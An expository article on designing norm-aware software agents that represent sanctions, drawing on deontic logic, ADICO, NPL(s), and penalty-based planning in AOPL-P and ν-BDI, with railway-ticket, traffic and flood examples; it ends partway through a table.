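# Making agents aware of the consequences of violating a norm

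## What can follow from breaking a norm

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one environment. If people with different aims built them, nobody can assume that the agents will behave well towards each other. Human societies handle this problem largely with norms, and computer scientists have given norms to software agents since the 1990s. A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits certain agents to do something under certain conditions, and that those agents are able to break. They need to know what would happen if they broke it, because otherwise they have no basis for choosing whether to obey.

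*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) considers a commuter who can take the train to work, where a passenger must have a valid ticket or else pay a fine. This norm is an obligation, which requires the passenger to bring something about. A prohibition requires the passenger to refrain from something, such as making phone calls in the carriage. A permission allows something, so nobody can violate it. A violation is an action or state that a norm in force forbids, such as the phone call, or the absence of one that it requires, such as having a ticket. A sanction is the reaction of an institution or another agent to a violation, in this case the fine. Some writers also count rewards for compliance as sanctions, but here the word means only penalties.

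In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012), an agent receives one sanction for failing to meet an obligation by its deadline, but a separate sanction each time it violates a prohibition. A passenger who makes three forbidden calls can therefore expect three fines.

### Regimentation and enforcement

A railway can put barriers in front of its platforms that open only for a valid ticket. This is regimentation, where the designer makes the violation impossible. If the barrier works, the passenger's only decision is whether to travel. Under enforcement, the railway instead leaves the platforms open, sends inspectors through the trains and fines the people they catch without a ticket.

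Software allows two forms of regimentation, which Criado Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, calls mediation and hard-wiring. In mediation, a trusted component stands between the agents and the resources or message channels they use, and blocks whatever the norms forbid. Hard-wiring means writing the norm into the agent's own program, so that the agent never has the option to deviate. This requires access to the agent's internals, which the designer of an open system does not have, because anyone's agent may join.

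There are also reasons to let agents break a norm even where a barrier could stop them. Rule-writers cannot foresee every situation in which a rule will apply. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their family. Criado Pacheco lists three reasons a system may have to tolerate violations, or may even prefer them: controlling every action is impossible, agents may gain more by breaking a norm, and some violations serve a cooperative purpose. Private gain is a reason for the agent more than for the designer, but the other two are good reasons for a designer to allow violations. She also reports a stronger claim by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, that no organisation has ever succeeded without coordinated and systematic violation of its norms. That is hard to prove, but work-to-rule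 strikes illustrate the idea, because employees disrupt an organisation by following its rules exactly.

The drawback of enforcement is that it responds only after the harm has happened. Many systems therefore combine the two approaches. They block violations that would damage the integrity of the application, and use sanctions where a norm is hard to check in advance or where breaking it might occasionally be right. In one design that Criado Pacheco describes, the platform blocks unauthorised access to the organisation and enforces obligations through institutional sanctions.

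Enforcement also depends on how the agents are designed, because a fine deters a program only if the program represents fines and weighs them when choosing its actions.

### Four kinds of consequence

The obvious consequence of riding without a ticket is a fine, but there are others, and some do not depend on an inspector.

Sanctions by an institution require the most machinery. The organisation in the model of Alechina and colleagues continuously monitors what the agents do, evaluates the effects, works out which norms are in force, checks for violations and imposes sanctions. In that model every violation is sanctioned, but on a real train this happens only if the inspector is in the right carriage and chooses to act. Criado Pacheco separates the norm that regulates behaviour from the procedural norm that tells somebody to punish violations. In her example, one norm forbids students to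 speak during an exam and another obliges teachers to fail those who do. The two norms are not logically connected, and a lenient teacher may leave a violation unpunished. Some violations also escape sanction because they take place outside the part of the world that the institution can observe. Others it can check for only periodically or at random.

Peers react too. Other passengers may stare at a fare-dodger, a colleague who hears the story may trust him less, and an agent that cheated a trading partner may find no new ones. Sometimes the wronged party retaliates, or bystanders pass on their opinion of the violator, so that agents who never saw the violation refuse to deal with it. Somebody has to notice the violation, but it need not be an official. *Modelling Normative Awareness* (Rauwolf, Balke and De Vos, 2013) gives the example of a "no smoking" sign that the authority behind it never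 enforces, where people nearby may still shame a smoker. An agent that estimates its risk only from the number of inspectors will underestimate it in such cases.

A violation can also create a new duty, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. Winikoff and colleagues observe that the "or else" part of a norm reads like an action but is usually another norm. The passenger who had no ticket must now pay a fine. He can break that norm too and so bring on another, and the sequence ends only at a punishment that somebody can force on him. The money is a loss that an agent can weigh against the price of a ticket, but the duty to pay it also changes what the agent has to do next, and ignoring it may get the agent into deeper trouble. Detection matters for some duties and not others. The duty to pay the fine normally begins when the inspector writes it out, whereas a duty to make good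 the unpaid fare, if the rules contain one, begins with the ride.

The last kind of consequence is the effect on others that occurs even if nobody notices the violation. The railway loses the fare whether or not an inspector comes through, and a suitcase that blocks an emergency exit endangers the whole carriage from the moment its owner puts it there. The early models of norm-aware agents mostly leave this effect out. In the language of Alechina and colleagues, the priority of an obligation is the priority of avoiding its sanction, and they state that their agent acts to avoid sanctions and does not value what the obligation achieves. Such an agent has no reason to respect a norm whose violation carries no sanction, however much harm the violation does. Winikoff and colleagues go somewhat further by marking the ticket price as a cost that supports the public good, so an agent that cares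 about the public good counts the price as lower. But riding without a ticket still carries only an expected fine and a loss of reputation, so the harm to others appears only indirectly, in the lower price the agent assigns to buying a ticket.

Breaking a social norm can also weaken the norm itself. If people see that nobody buys tickets any more, they stop expecting it of each other, and a social norm that nobody expects anyone to follow no longer exists. Rauwolf and colleagues contrast this with law as legal positivists understand it, where a rule is valid because an authority issued it and remains valid when someone breaks it. Because violations weaken a social norm by changing what others expect, the effect depends mostly on violations they see or hear about.

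An agent can also punish itself, as people do when they feel guilty, which requires no outside observer. Criado Pacheco found little work on this in multi-agent systems.

Designers should therefore record the consequences that depend on someone noticing the violation separately from those that happen regardless. If a single figure covers both and the agent multiplies it by the chance of getting caught, the agent will discount harm to other people just because it is unlikely to be caught.

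### Knowing, predicting and choosing

An agent's program can contain this information without the agent being aware of it. Rauwolf and colleagues based their definition of normative awareness on situation awareness, a concept rooted in military aviation. Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. Applied to norms, these levels become perceiving the norms, comprehending them, and predicting how actions and norms will affect each other. Rauwolf and colleagues see little difference between perceiving a norm and perceiving any other fact. They think norms are special when it comes to prediction, because the consequences of a violation depend on the beliefs and motives of other agents. Predicting those consequences therefore requires the violator to have at least a rough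 model of other minds.

Prediction alone does not determine which action to take. A pilot with a perfect forecast of where every aircraft will be in two minutes still needs a destination. Rauwolf and colleagues address this by including the agent's personal norms, its own sense of obligation, in the highest level of awareness. For someone building the agent, it is more useful to treat three abilities separately, because each can be missing while the others work.

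The agent has to know that a norm applies to it. In a refinement of the train case, Winikoff and colleagues exempt children under five at all times and people of 65 or over outside peak hours, so the agent must check age and time of day to tell whether it is violating the norm. It also has to predict what a violation could lead to, such as an inspection, a fine, a damaged reputation, or a lost fare for the operator. Finally, the prediction has to affect its choice. A program that can state the exact fine but picks its route as if the fine were zero fails only this last requirement.

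An agent's compliance shows little about whether it is aware of the consequences of breaking a norm. Criado Pacheco describes a family of norm-oriented agents that put norms above their own goals, some of which follow every norm they recognise. An agent that does so buys its ticket every morning, and would do so just as reliably if the fine were a thousand times larger or if there were no fine.

The idea that an agent should do better than this goes back to *Deliberative Normative Agents*, a 1999 workshop paper by Castelfranchi, Dignum, Jonker and Treur. The paper holds that violating norms intelligently can be useful, as can complying with them, and that an agent capable of such violation must represent its norms explicitly. In the proposed architecture, norms serve as meta-goals, which are goals about the agent's own deliberation. A norm can therefore influence which goals the agent generates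 and selects, and which plans it makes and chooses. The ticket norm might create the goal of obtaining a ticket, or count against a plan that leaves no room for buying one. Criado Pacheco objects that the paper names the tasks such an agent should carry out without specifying how to perform them. Much of the later work does specify this, relying mainly on two models of an agent.

### Two models of an agent

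A BDI agent works with beliefs, desires and intentions, and its programmer supplies a library of plans. Each plan names the goal it serves, a condition under which the agent may use it, and a body of steps, some of which may set further goals. When a goal comes up, the agent looks for a plan whose condition agrees with its current beliefs and commits to carrying it out. This commitment is its intention. A goal-plan tree is a diagram of the library, with the alternative plans under each goal and the steps under each plan. Selecting plans this way is quick and easy to inspect, but Winikoff and colleagues point out that BDI platforms do not provide look-ahead, so the agent does not work out what state a course of action will bring about before selecting it. Somebody must therefore attach the consequences of a violation to the plans or add a component that computes them.

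A Markov decision process (MDP) starts from the consequences. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative for costs. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what it can lead to, with each possible next state weighted by its probability:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

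The sum is over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each of them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this model, boarding without a ticket leads with some probability to a state in which the agent has been caught. The agent may then have new choices, such as paying the fine or ignoring it, so the model can represent a chain of new duties well. However, it does not distinguish a sanction from a price. It represents a parking fine of 40 euros and a parking fee of 40 euros by the same number, and it counts harm to strangers only if the designer has included that harm in the reward.

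### What a norm-aware agent should be able to do

For Alechina and colleagues, an agent is norm-aware if it can weigh its goals against the norms and their sanctions before committing to a plan. Winikoff and colleagues break awareness down into three observable behaviours, using the example of a commuter who can walk, drive, book a shared ride or take the train. The train plan is to go to the station, board, wait and get off. To comply with the norm, the agent must be able to add buying a ticket to this plan. It must also be able to violate the norm knowingly, by taking the possible fine into account and riding without a ticket anyway. Finally, it must be able to switch plans because of the norm. For example, it may choose to drive once it counts the price of the ticket or the likely fine, which an agent unaware of tickets would leave out by treating the train as free.

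Of the seven earlier approaches in their comparison, five allow deliberate violation and none is credited with adding steps. That last judgment seems a little strict, because the language of Alechina and colleagues turns an obligation into a goal with its own deadline, and the agent then schedules a plan to achieve it. The extra errand does get done, but as a separate task rather than as a step within the journey that made it necessary.

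A simple test of compliance would miss a switch of plans. The commuter who drives because of the ticket norm never becomes a passenger, so the norm never applies to him and he cannot violate it. A railway that counted only fare-dodgers would record an improvement, even though it had lost a customer.

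## Writing sanctions into the norm

A program needs information about sanctions in a form it can compute with, one that links violating a norm to the consequences. The oldest way of making this link comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition.

### Defining a duty by its breach

In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining an obligation by what its breach brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives a definition equivalent to this:

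OB p = □(¬p → s)

Here OB p means that p is obligatory, □ means "necessarily", and s stands for the sanction. Having a ticket is obligatory if lacking one necessarily brings the sanction. Anderson added the axiom ¬□s, which means that the sanction is avoidable. Without this axiom, s could hold in every possible situation. The sanction would then follow from failing to do any given thing, so the definition would make everything obligatory.

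If s means that somebody has actually imposed the sanction, then a single passenger who rides without a ticket and escapes the fine shows that tickets were never obligatory. Anderson's other reading, that s means liability to sanction, avoids this problem because the passenger is liable from the moment he rides, whether or not an inspector comes.

The main objection is that some duties have no sanction attached. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which encodes duties in a logic-programming language, gives the example "be kind to strangers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about duties whose neglect nobody has a right to punish. One reply is to let s mean only that someone has violated a normative demand. The definition then covers kindness, but it explains obligation in terms of demands, which looks circular. Circularity matters to a philosopher who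 wants an analysis of duty, but hardly at all to a programmer. For the programmer, the problem is that s now records a violation but not what happens next, so a program has to store the violation and the sanction as separate facts.

John-Jules Meyer adapted Anderson's idea to actions in 1988. He used dynamic logic, in which [α]φ means that φ holds after someone performs the action α. In his later retrospective, Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, writes the definition of a forbidden action as

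Fα = [α]V

where V marks a violation state. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. This suits an agent better than Anderson's version, because the agent can take an action it is considering and check whether V would hold afterwards.

But many actions can be done in more than one way. A passenger can make a phone call in the quiet carriage, which breaks a rule, or in the corridor, which does not. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* distinguishes a version in which an action is forbidden if every way of doing it leads to a violation from one in which it is forbidden if at least one way does. Phoning is permitted under the first version and forbidden under the second, and both versions have implausible theorems.

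A single V is also too coarse. Once a passenger is riding without a ticket, V is true and stays true while he reads his newspaper, so the formula forbids reading too. Meyer describes a refinement he developed with Frank Dignum and Roel Wieringa, which compares the states before and after the action. An action that creates a violation makes things worse, one that removes a violation makes things better, and reading the newspaper does neither. Looking only at the final state can also permit too much. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that if opening a door is permitted after killing the president, the original logic permits the whole sequence.

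Later logics therefore attached labels to violations. Numbering violations by norm let a program tell a missing ticket from a forbidden phone call, but not one forbidden call from another. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) gives the example of a tenant who fails to pay rent month after month. The paper's label records the norm, the agent, when the behaviour began to count as a violation and when the violation occurred, so a program can count three forbidden calls separately.

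### Duties that begin with a violation

Paying a fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if another obligation has been violated. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives another example, in which a rule forbids fences around houses, but anyone who puts one up anyway must make it white. Dog owners must have a fence, and this obligation overrides the prohibition. A dog owner with a fence has therefore broken no rule, while someone with a white fence and no dog has broken the prohibition and then met the duty that followed. An agent that confused these two cases would treat the white fence, or the paid fine, as a form of compliance.

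Contrary-to-duty obligations are surprisingly hard to express in Standard Deontic Logic, the benchmark system of the field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that ordinary sets of sentences containing such a duty become inconsistent in many systems of this kind. A well-known set, named after Roderick Chisholm, concerns a party:

- You ought to go to the party.
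- If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming.
- If you do not go, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
- You do not go.

On one common translation, the first two sentences together imply that you ought to tell them, and the last two imply that you ought not to. Standard Deontic Logic has an axiom that rules out such conflicting obligations, so the set is contradictory in that logic, even though the sentences describe a common situation.

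Meyer reports that dynamic logic can represent such sets if each norm has its own violation marker. Dynamic logic also tracks order, so it can distinguish a duty to do something before the main action from a duty to do it during or after. It cannot express the last sentence, that you actually do not go, because it deals only with what would happen if someone performed an action. This limitation matters little for an agent that is still choosing, because the agent needs to know what its duties would be if it stayed at home.

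### The five parts of ADICO

Winikoff and colleagues write norms in ADICO rather than modal logic, which most designers do not use. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced the format, which is named after its five parts: attributes, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". The attributes specify which agents the norm applies to. The deontic is "must", "must not" or "may", and the aim is the action or state the norm concerns. The condition gives the circumstances in which the norm applies, and "or else" gives the consequence of violating it.

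The ticket norm in the table below comes from Winikoff and colleagues. The payment norm, which states its "or else", is an illustrative continuation.

| Part | Ticket norm | Payment norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | a passenger of public transport | a passenger whom an inspector has fined |
| Deontic | must | must |
| Aim | have a valid ticket | pay the fine |
| Condition | when riding public transport | within 14 days |
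| Or else | pay a fine | lose the amount from his wages |

The chain ends with the deduction from wages, because the passenger's employer can make it without his cooperation. If every sanction were just another duty, an agent would have little reason to comply, since it could ignore each new duty as easily as the one before.

A designer can also address the follow-up norm to someone other than the violator. The norm can oblige the inspector to collect the fine rather than the passenger to pay it, just as a teacher can have a duty to fail students who talk during an exam. The passenger agent then needs to consider what the inspector would do, and perhaps what would happen to a lenient inspector, rather than what it would do itself after receiving the fine.

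ADICO has no separate component for deadlines or for repairing a violation. Mellema and Dignum use a longer list: conditions that activate and deactivate the norm, a condition for fulfilment or violation, a deadline, a repair and a punishment. In their example, a norm against littering applies to an agent from the moment it enters a plaza until it leaves. Throwing rubbish on the ground violates the norm and activates a second one, which requires the agent to pick up the rubbish (the repair) within several time steps or pay a fine. An agent that reads both norms learns that it can drop the rubbish while its hands are full and come back for it, an option missing from a simple "litter and be fined" rule. Another list they discuss, drawn up for electronic institutions, also includes the mechanism for detecting violations, which is the entry an agent would need most to estimate its chance of being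 caught.

### Sanctions as objects of their own

In many programming languages for norms, a sanction is either another obligation or a fixed part of the norm it enforces. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) argue that the sanction should depend on the circumstances as well as the violation. Their language, NPL(s), extends the earlier language NPL and keeps sanctions in separate rules that norms refer to by name.

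An NPL(s) program contains facts and inference rules, norms, and sanction rules. A norm that creates an obligation looks like this:

`norm id: φ -> obligation(a, m, g, d) if unfulfilled: sr(args).`

When the condition φ becomes true, agent a has to bring about g by the deadline d, for as long as m remains true. If the agent achieves g in time, the obligation is fulfilled. If the deadline comes first, it is unfulfilled, and if m stops being true, it becomes inactive. The last part of the norm names the sanction rules to try when the obligation ends in a certain state. A designer can write "if fulfilled" instead, for a reward. The sanction rule itself has the form

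`sanction-rule sr(args): ρ -> sanction(a, s).`

where ρ is a further condition that must hold before agent a receives sanction s. Because the sanction rule is separate, several norms can use the same one, and the designer can change a penalty without touching the norms.

Yan and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has three seconds to achieve a state. When she fails, a sanction rule produces a fine of 20 because she is not in an emergency. This new fact, together with a stored multiplier of 10, activates a second norm, which gives Bob two seconds to fine her 200. If he does not, another sanction rule orders his removal from the system. If Alice read only the rule that sanctions her, she would expect a fine of 20 instead of 200.

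The interpreter computes facts about sanctions but does not carry the sanctions out. An agent must read those facts and act on them, or the environment must respond automatically, as when a traffic light camera issues a fine. For example, the sanction of removing Bob works only if the platform can remove him.

The agent architecture built around NPL(s) follows the sanctioning process model in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016). The model has two stores of information, De Jure, which contains the norms and sanctions, and De Facto, which records the sanctions agents chose and applied and how they turned out. A Detector identifies behaviour that a norm regulates, an Evaluator decides whether it is a violation and which sanction fits, and an Executor applies the sanction. A Controller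 monitors whether the sanction worked, and a Legislator revises the norms using the history in De Facto.

In the version by Yan and colleagues, each agent has its own NPL(s) engine, which combines the De Jure program with the agent's beliefs. When an obligation becomes active or a sanction rule applies, the engine adds that fact to the beliefs, and the new belief triggers one of the agent's plans. The engine performs detection, and every other capability is an ordinary BDI plan. Two agents can therefore respond to the same sanction fact in different ways, and a designer can leave out capabilities an agent does not need.

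They applied the design to myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. A valve agent estimates the flow rate, and a unit agent, which runs the filling station, sanctions it when bottles contain the wrong amount. The valve agent must adjust its estimate if its record falls below a threshold, and must start a cleaning procedure after three violations in a row, since residue may have clogged the valve. A plant agent supervises the unit agents, and after five violations in a row it stops sending orders to the unit or calls a human to repair the station.

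The case study shows that the language can express context-dependent sanctions, but not that the sanctions improve the filling, because Yan and colleagues left experiments in the real plant for later. They also assumed that Executors always obey, and left out the Controller and the Legislator. Their agents use the rules mainly to sanction one another. An agent considering a violation could use the same rules in advance by supposing that it had missed the deadline, checking each ρ against its beliefs and collecting the resulting sanctions, but Yan and colleagues did not try this in the case study.

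Yan and colleagues released the code and planned to use the explicit rules to explain how norms operate in a system, and to connect sanctions directly to the environment. In later work, Winikoff and colleagues instead record the "or else" as a property of the plan that violates the norm. This works on unmodified BDI platforms, but the programmer has to estimate the consequence beforehand, whereas NPL(s) derives it from the situation. Their 2026 comparison includes JaCaMo, the platform underlying NPL(s), but not NPL(s) itself.

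### Choosing the sanction

Nardin and colleagues proposed their typology because computer scientists had studied norms closely and sanctions much less. One dimension, polarity, separates penalties from rewards. All the sanctions at myJoghurt are negative, but they serve different purposes. Adjusting the flow estimate is meant to guide the valve agent, while excluding a unit from new orders prevents it from spoiling more bottles. A designer who knows the purpose can make several other choices more easily.

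The penalty can be fixed or graded. A fixed penalty is easier to write and predict. The policy language AOPL-P, for example, attaches penalties to rules as plain numbers. A graded penalty can reflect how serious or frequent the violations are, but then the agent has to know its own record. At myJoghurt, a valve agent with two consecutive violations faces a different consequence for the same mistake than one with none.

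Some sanctions take money or goods, and others affect what people think of the violator. When the myJoghurt plant agent lowers its opinion of a unit, the unit loses nothing immediately but may lose orders later. Emotions can also act as sanctions. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) simulates customers queuing outside a shop, who respond with anger or disdain when they see someone jump the queue. Each reaction weakens at every time step and disappears after two. The paper's notation for a sanction names both the agent that gives it and the one that receives it, as when Alice gives Bob a negative sanction for jumping the queue. ADICO has no field for the agent that gives the sanction, so an agent that relies on it cannot tell whose reaction to predict.

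*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) points out that a sanction need not harm the violator immediately, and may only delay later rewards or make them less likely. In an MDP with γ below 1, a designer who postpones a penalty also weakens it. Other reactions take away some of the violator's abilities, and how much this harms it depends on what it had planned to do with them.

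The designer also has to decide who reacts to a violation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) contrasts centralised, formal sanctions, such as coercion by the state, with decentralised, informal ones, which range from physical harm to exclusion, criticism or a reminder of how to behave. A sanction can also be formal without being fully centralised. In medieval Iceland, central courts decided who was guilty, but enforcement was decentralised.

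Peer sanctions are the hardest to write into a norm. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people learn from their surroundings which reactions express disapproval, and an important function of a sanction is to signal what is normal to everyone who sees or hears of it. A designer can write down the full amount and conditions of a fine, but only a rough estimate of the stares in the carriage, which the agent should correct as it gains experience.

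### The ticket norm in full

The program below is the ticket norm written in the style of NPL(s). P is the passenger, T is the trip, and the amounts and time limits are made up.

```
norm ticket: aboard(P,T) & not exempt(P,T)
    -> obligation(P, aboard(P,T), has_ticket(P,T), departs(T))
    if unfulfilled: first(P,T), repeated(P,T).

sanction-rule first(P,T): not fined_before(P) & not machine_broken(T)
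    -> sanction(P, fine(T,60)).

sanction-rule repeated(P,T): fined_before(P) & not machine_broken(T)
    -> sanction(P, fine(T,120)).

norm payment: sanction(P, fine(T,X)) & inspected(P,T)
    -> obligation(P, true, paid(P,T,X), '14 days')
    if unfulfilled: collect(P,T,X).

sanction-rule collect(P,T,X) -> sanction(P, deduct_from_wages(X)).
```

A passenger who is not exempt must have a ticket by the time the train leaves. If he steps off before then, the obligation becomes inactive. If he stays on without one, he becomes liable to a fine of 60, or 120 if he has a previous fine, unless the ticket machine was out of order. He owes the money only if an inspector checks him on that trip, which separates liability from punishment as Anderson's second reading does. Without the letter T, he would have to pay for today's ride if he were inspected next week, even with a valid ticket for that later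 trip.

The program covers only what the railway does to the passenger. A norm-aware agent also needs the other consequences, so the designer should store a record such as this one beside it:

| Consequence | Who has to notice | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 60 or 120 | an inspector on that trip | within 14 days of the inspection |
| Deduction from wages | the railway's accounts office | after 14 days without payment |
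| Disapproval and lost trust | other passengers, or people they tell | during the ride or later |
| Lost fare for the railway | nobody | at once |

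## Checking a plan for violations before acting

Knowing the penalty for riding without a ticket helps an agent only if it notices that a plan it is considering includes such a ride. To notice this before boarding, the agent must work out which norms will be in force at each point in the plan and compare them with what it intends to do there.

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) presents a planner that makes this comparison and adds up the penalties. The planner uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. In planning, each answer set describes a possible plan and its results, and the programmer can specify which plans the solver should prefer.

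### Which norms apply at each step

The planner reads norms written in AOPL-P, an extension of the policy language AOPL, which Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008. Each norm is either strict or defeasible. A strict norm applies whenever its condition is true. A defeasible norm, marked with the word "normally", is overridden by a strict norm that contradicts it or by another defeasible norm that the policy ranks higher. In one test scenario, an agent normally must not enter a room that is on fire, but it may if it has protective equipment.

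The word "strict" is a little misleading, because it means only that the norm has no exceptions. An agent can violate a strict norm just as it can violate one with exceptions. For example, the norm against rolling past a stop sign is strict, but an agent driving a car in a hurry can still break it and take the penalty.

Two defeasible norms can also contradict each other without either ranking higher. The solver then finds one answer set in which the action is permitted and another in which it is forbidden. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a sign of a badly written policy. They assume that policies contain none and leave the problem for later work.

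Every norm has a label, and a separate statement attaches penalty points to that label. The norm about pedestrians looks like this:

```
r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
penalty(r6(L), 3)
```

The car must stop at location L if pedestrians are crossing there, and it gets 3 penalty points for each time step when it should stop but doesn't. A norm can have several penalty statements with different conditions, so the points for speeding can rise with the speed.

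A Python program translates the norms and penalties into answer set programming. For each time step of a candidate plan, the solver works out the state of the world, finds the norms whose conditions are true in that state, and drops those that another norm overrides. It then adds a penalty if the plan

- includes an action that is not permitted,
- leaves out an action that is obligatory, or
- includes an action that the agent is obliged not to do.

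The solver has to test for the first and last cases separately because AOPL treats "not permitted" and "obliged not to" as different statements, even though they sound the same. For each violation, the solver records the norm, the points and the time step, so the agent can explain how it reached its point total.

The plan's total penalty is the sum of these points. An action that breaks two norms incurs both penalties, and a violation that lasts three steps incurs its penalty three times, so the total depends partly on how finely the designer divides time. The sum also assumes that every penalty is certain and that points for different norms can be added together.

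### Telling bad plans apart

The main example is a self-driving car in a small town with fourteen locations. Tummala and Inclezan chose a scale of 1 to 3 points for illustration and expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real values.

| Violation | Points |
|---|---|
| Driving more than 5 mph over a limit below 55 mph | 1 if less than 10 mph over, 2 if 10 to 19, 3 if 20 or more |
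| Driving more than 10 mph over a limit of 55 mph or higher | 2 if up to 19 mph over, 3 if 20 or more |
| Rolling past a stop sign | 2 |
| Entering a "Do not enter" road | 3 |
| Moving while a school bus is stopped | 3 |
| Not stopping for pedestrians | 3 |
| Crossing on a red light | 3 |

An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan (2023) had no penalties. In its "safe" and "normal" modes, the agent never broke a norm, while in its "risky" mode, meant for emergencies, it ignored the norms and looked for the plan with the fewest actions. The table below compares three plans that a risky agent might find for getting the car from location 6 to location 1. The points are calculated from the penalties above, assuming that the car commits no other violations.

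| Plan | Violations | Actions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 5, 4 and 3 | Does not stop for pedestrians, and may cross on red | 4 | 3, or 6 if the light is red |
| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last stretch at 65 mph | Enters a "Do not enter" road, and drives 20 mph over the limit | 4 | 6 |
| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last stretch at 45 mph | Enters a "Do not enter" road | 4 | 3 |

Each plan has four actions, so the risky mode ranked them equally. Counting penalties ranks the two routes through location 8 differently. But if the light is green, driving on while people are crossing carries the same 3-point penalty as entering a closed road, so the first and last plans still rank equally.

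The number of actions is also a poor measure of urgency, because driving down a street is one action at any speed. Tummala and Inclezan therefore gave each action a duration. Driving a stretch of road takes 5 time units above 55 mph, 10 at 36 to 55 mph and 15 at lower speeds. Stopping takes 2 units.

The next example is a trip from location 6 to location 10. The fastest plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 points: 3 for entering the "Do not enter" road and 12 for exceeding the speed limit by at least 20 mph on all four stretches. A longer route, on which the car follows the norms and waits for a school bus, takes 67 time units and incurs no points.

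The agent chooses the first plan in emergency mode and the second plan otherwise. In emergency mode, it minimises time and uses points only to break ties, so it would accept any number of ordinary points to save a single time unit. Otherwise, it minimises points first and time second, so it would accept any delay to avoid one point. The framework can also express a compromise, in which the agent must arrive within a time limit and collects as few points as it can on the way.

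### Ruling out harm to people

An emergency agent that prioritizes time would drive through a group of pedestrians if this got it to its destination sooner. To prevent this, Tummala and Inclezan raised the penalty for violating the norms on pedestrians and school buses to 50 points and marked it as a "high penalty". They also added a constraint that discards every plan containing a high penalty, however much time the plan saves. The constraint uses the number 50 only to identify these violations.

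A constraint like this can leave the agent with no plan if every option harms somebody, as in the trolley problem. For such cases, the designer can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise high penalties before considering anything else.

One test scenario shows the benefit and limits of the refinement. The car has to get from location 6 to location 4 in an emergency, and pedestrians are crossing at location 5. The older risky agent drives straight through. The new agent stops for them, but it approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a street with a limit of 25. Only the norms about pedestrians and school buses carry the high penalty, so the dangerous approach counts as ordinary speeding. Driving at 65 mph would have scored the same, because both speeds take 5 time units and incur the maximum of 3 points.

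### Plan quality and run times

Tummala and Inclezan compared their framework with the older one in the traffic domain and in a nine-room building. In the building, an agent must reach a particular room through doors that may be locked or open only one way. Some rooms are on fire or contaminated. The norms include using a key before a badge and not using the badge more than three times.

The table shows the range of average run times in seconds, taken over ten runs of each scenario.

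| | Rooms, 14 scenarios | Traffic, 10 scenarios with 6 speeds | Traffic, 3 scenarios with 11 speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older framework | 2.3–3.4 | 0.6–1.8 | 0.6–1.2 |
| AOPL-P | 0.15–0.42 | 3.6–5.5 | 12.6–18.6 |
| AOPL-P, improved version | not reported | 2.6–3.4 | 4.5–6.0 |

In the rooms, both frameworks found plans of the same length, but the new one was several times faster. Tummala and Inclezan think the older framework is slower because it computes more complicated measures, such as the percentage of a plan's actions that are explicitly permitted.

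In traffic, the new framework was slower because it has to choose a speed for every stretch of road as well as a route. The improved version saves time by ignoring norms about actions the car cannot take at that moment, such as stopping at a place where it isn't. Taking several seconds may be acceptable when planning a trip, but not when deciding whether to brake.

The new planner took longer but produced better plans. The older normal mode sometimes drove at 5 mph where the limit was 25, because speed did not affect the number of actions. The new non-emergency mode stayed close to the limit. In six of the thirteen traffic scenarios, the older risky mode found a shorter plan than the new emergency mode, because the new agent stopped for people. These comparisons judge plans by time, penalties and harm, which the older planner was not designed to consider, so they are better evidence of what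 a planner should measure than of how well either one searches.

### Filling in a plan in a different way

AOPL-P builds a plan from individual actions, whereas a BDI agent takes one from its library. An earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck made BDI agents comply with a norm by suppressing the plans that would violate it. This can remove too much, because a library plan usually contains variables, and perhaps only some of their values lead to a violation.

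*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) proposes an agent architecture called ν-BDI that keeps the plan and examines each way of filling it in. In the paper's example, area 1 floods, and the agent plans to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area, and deploy emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from a nearby area, in this case 2, 3 or 4.

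Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. The agent's beliefs allow six ways to fill in the plan:

| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Evacuation norm | Deployment norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
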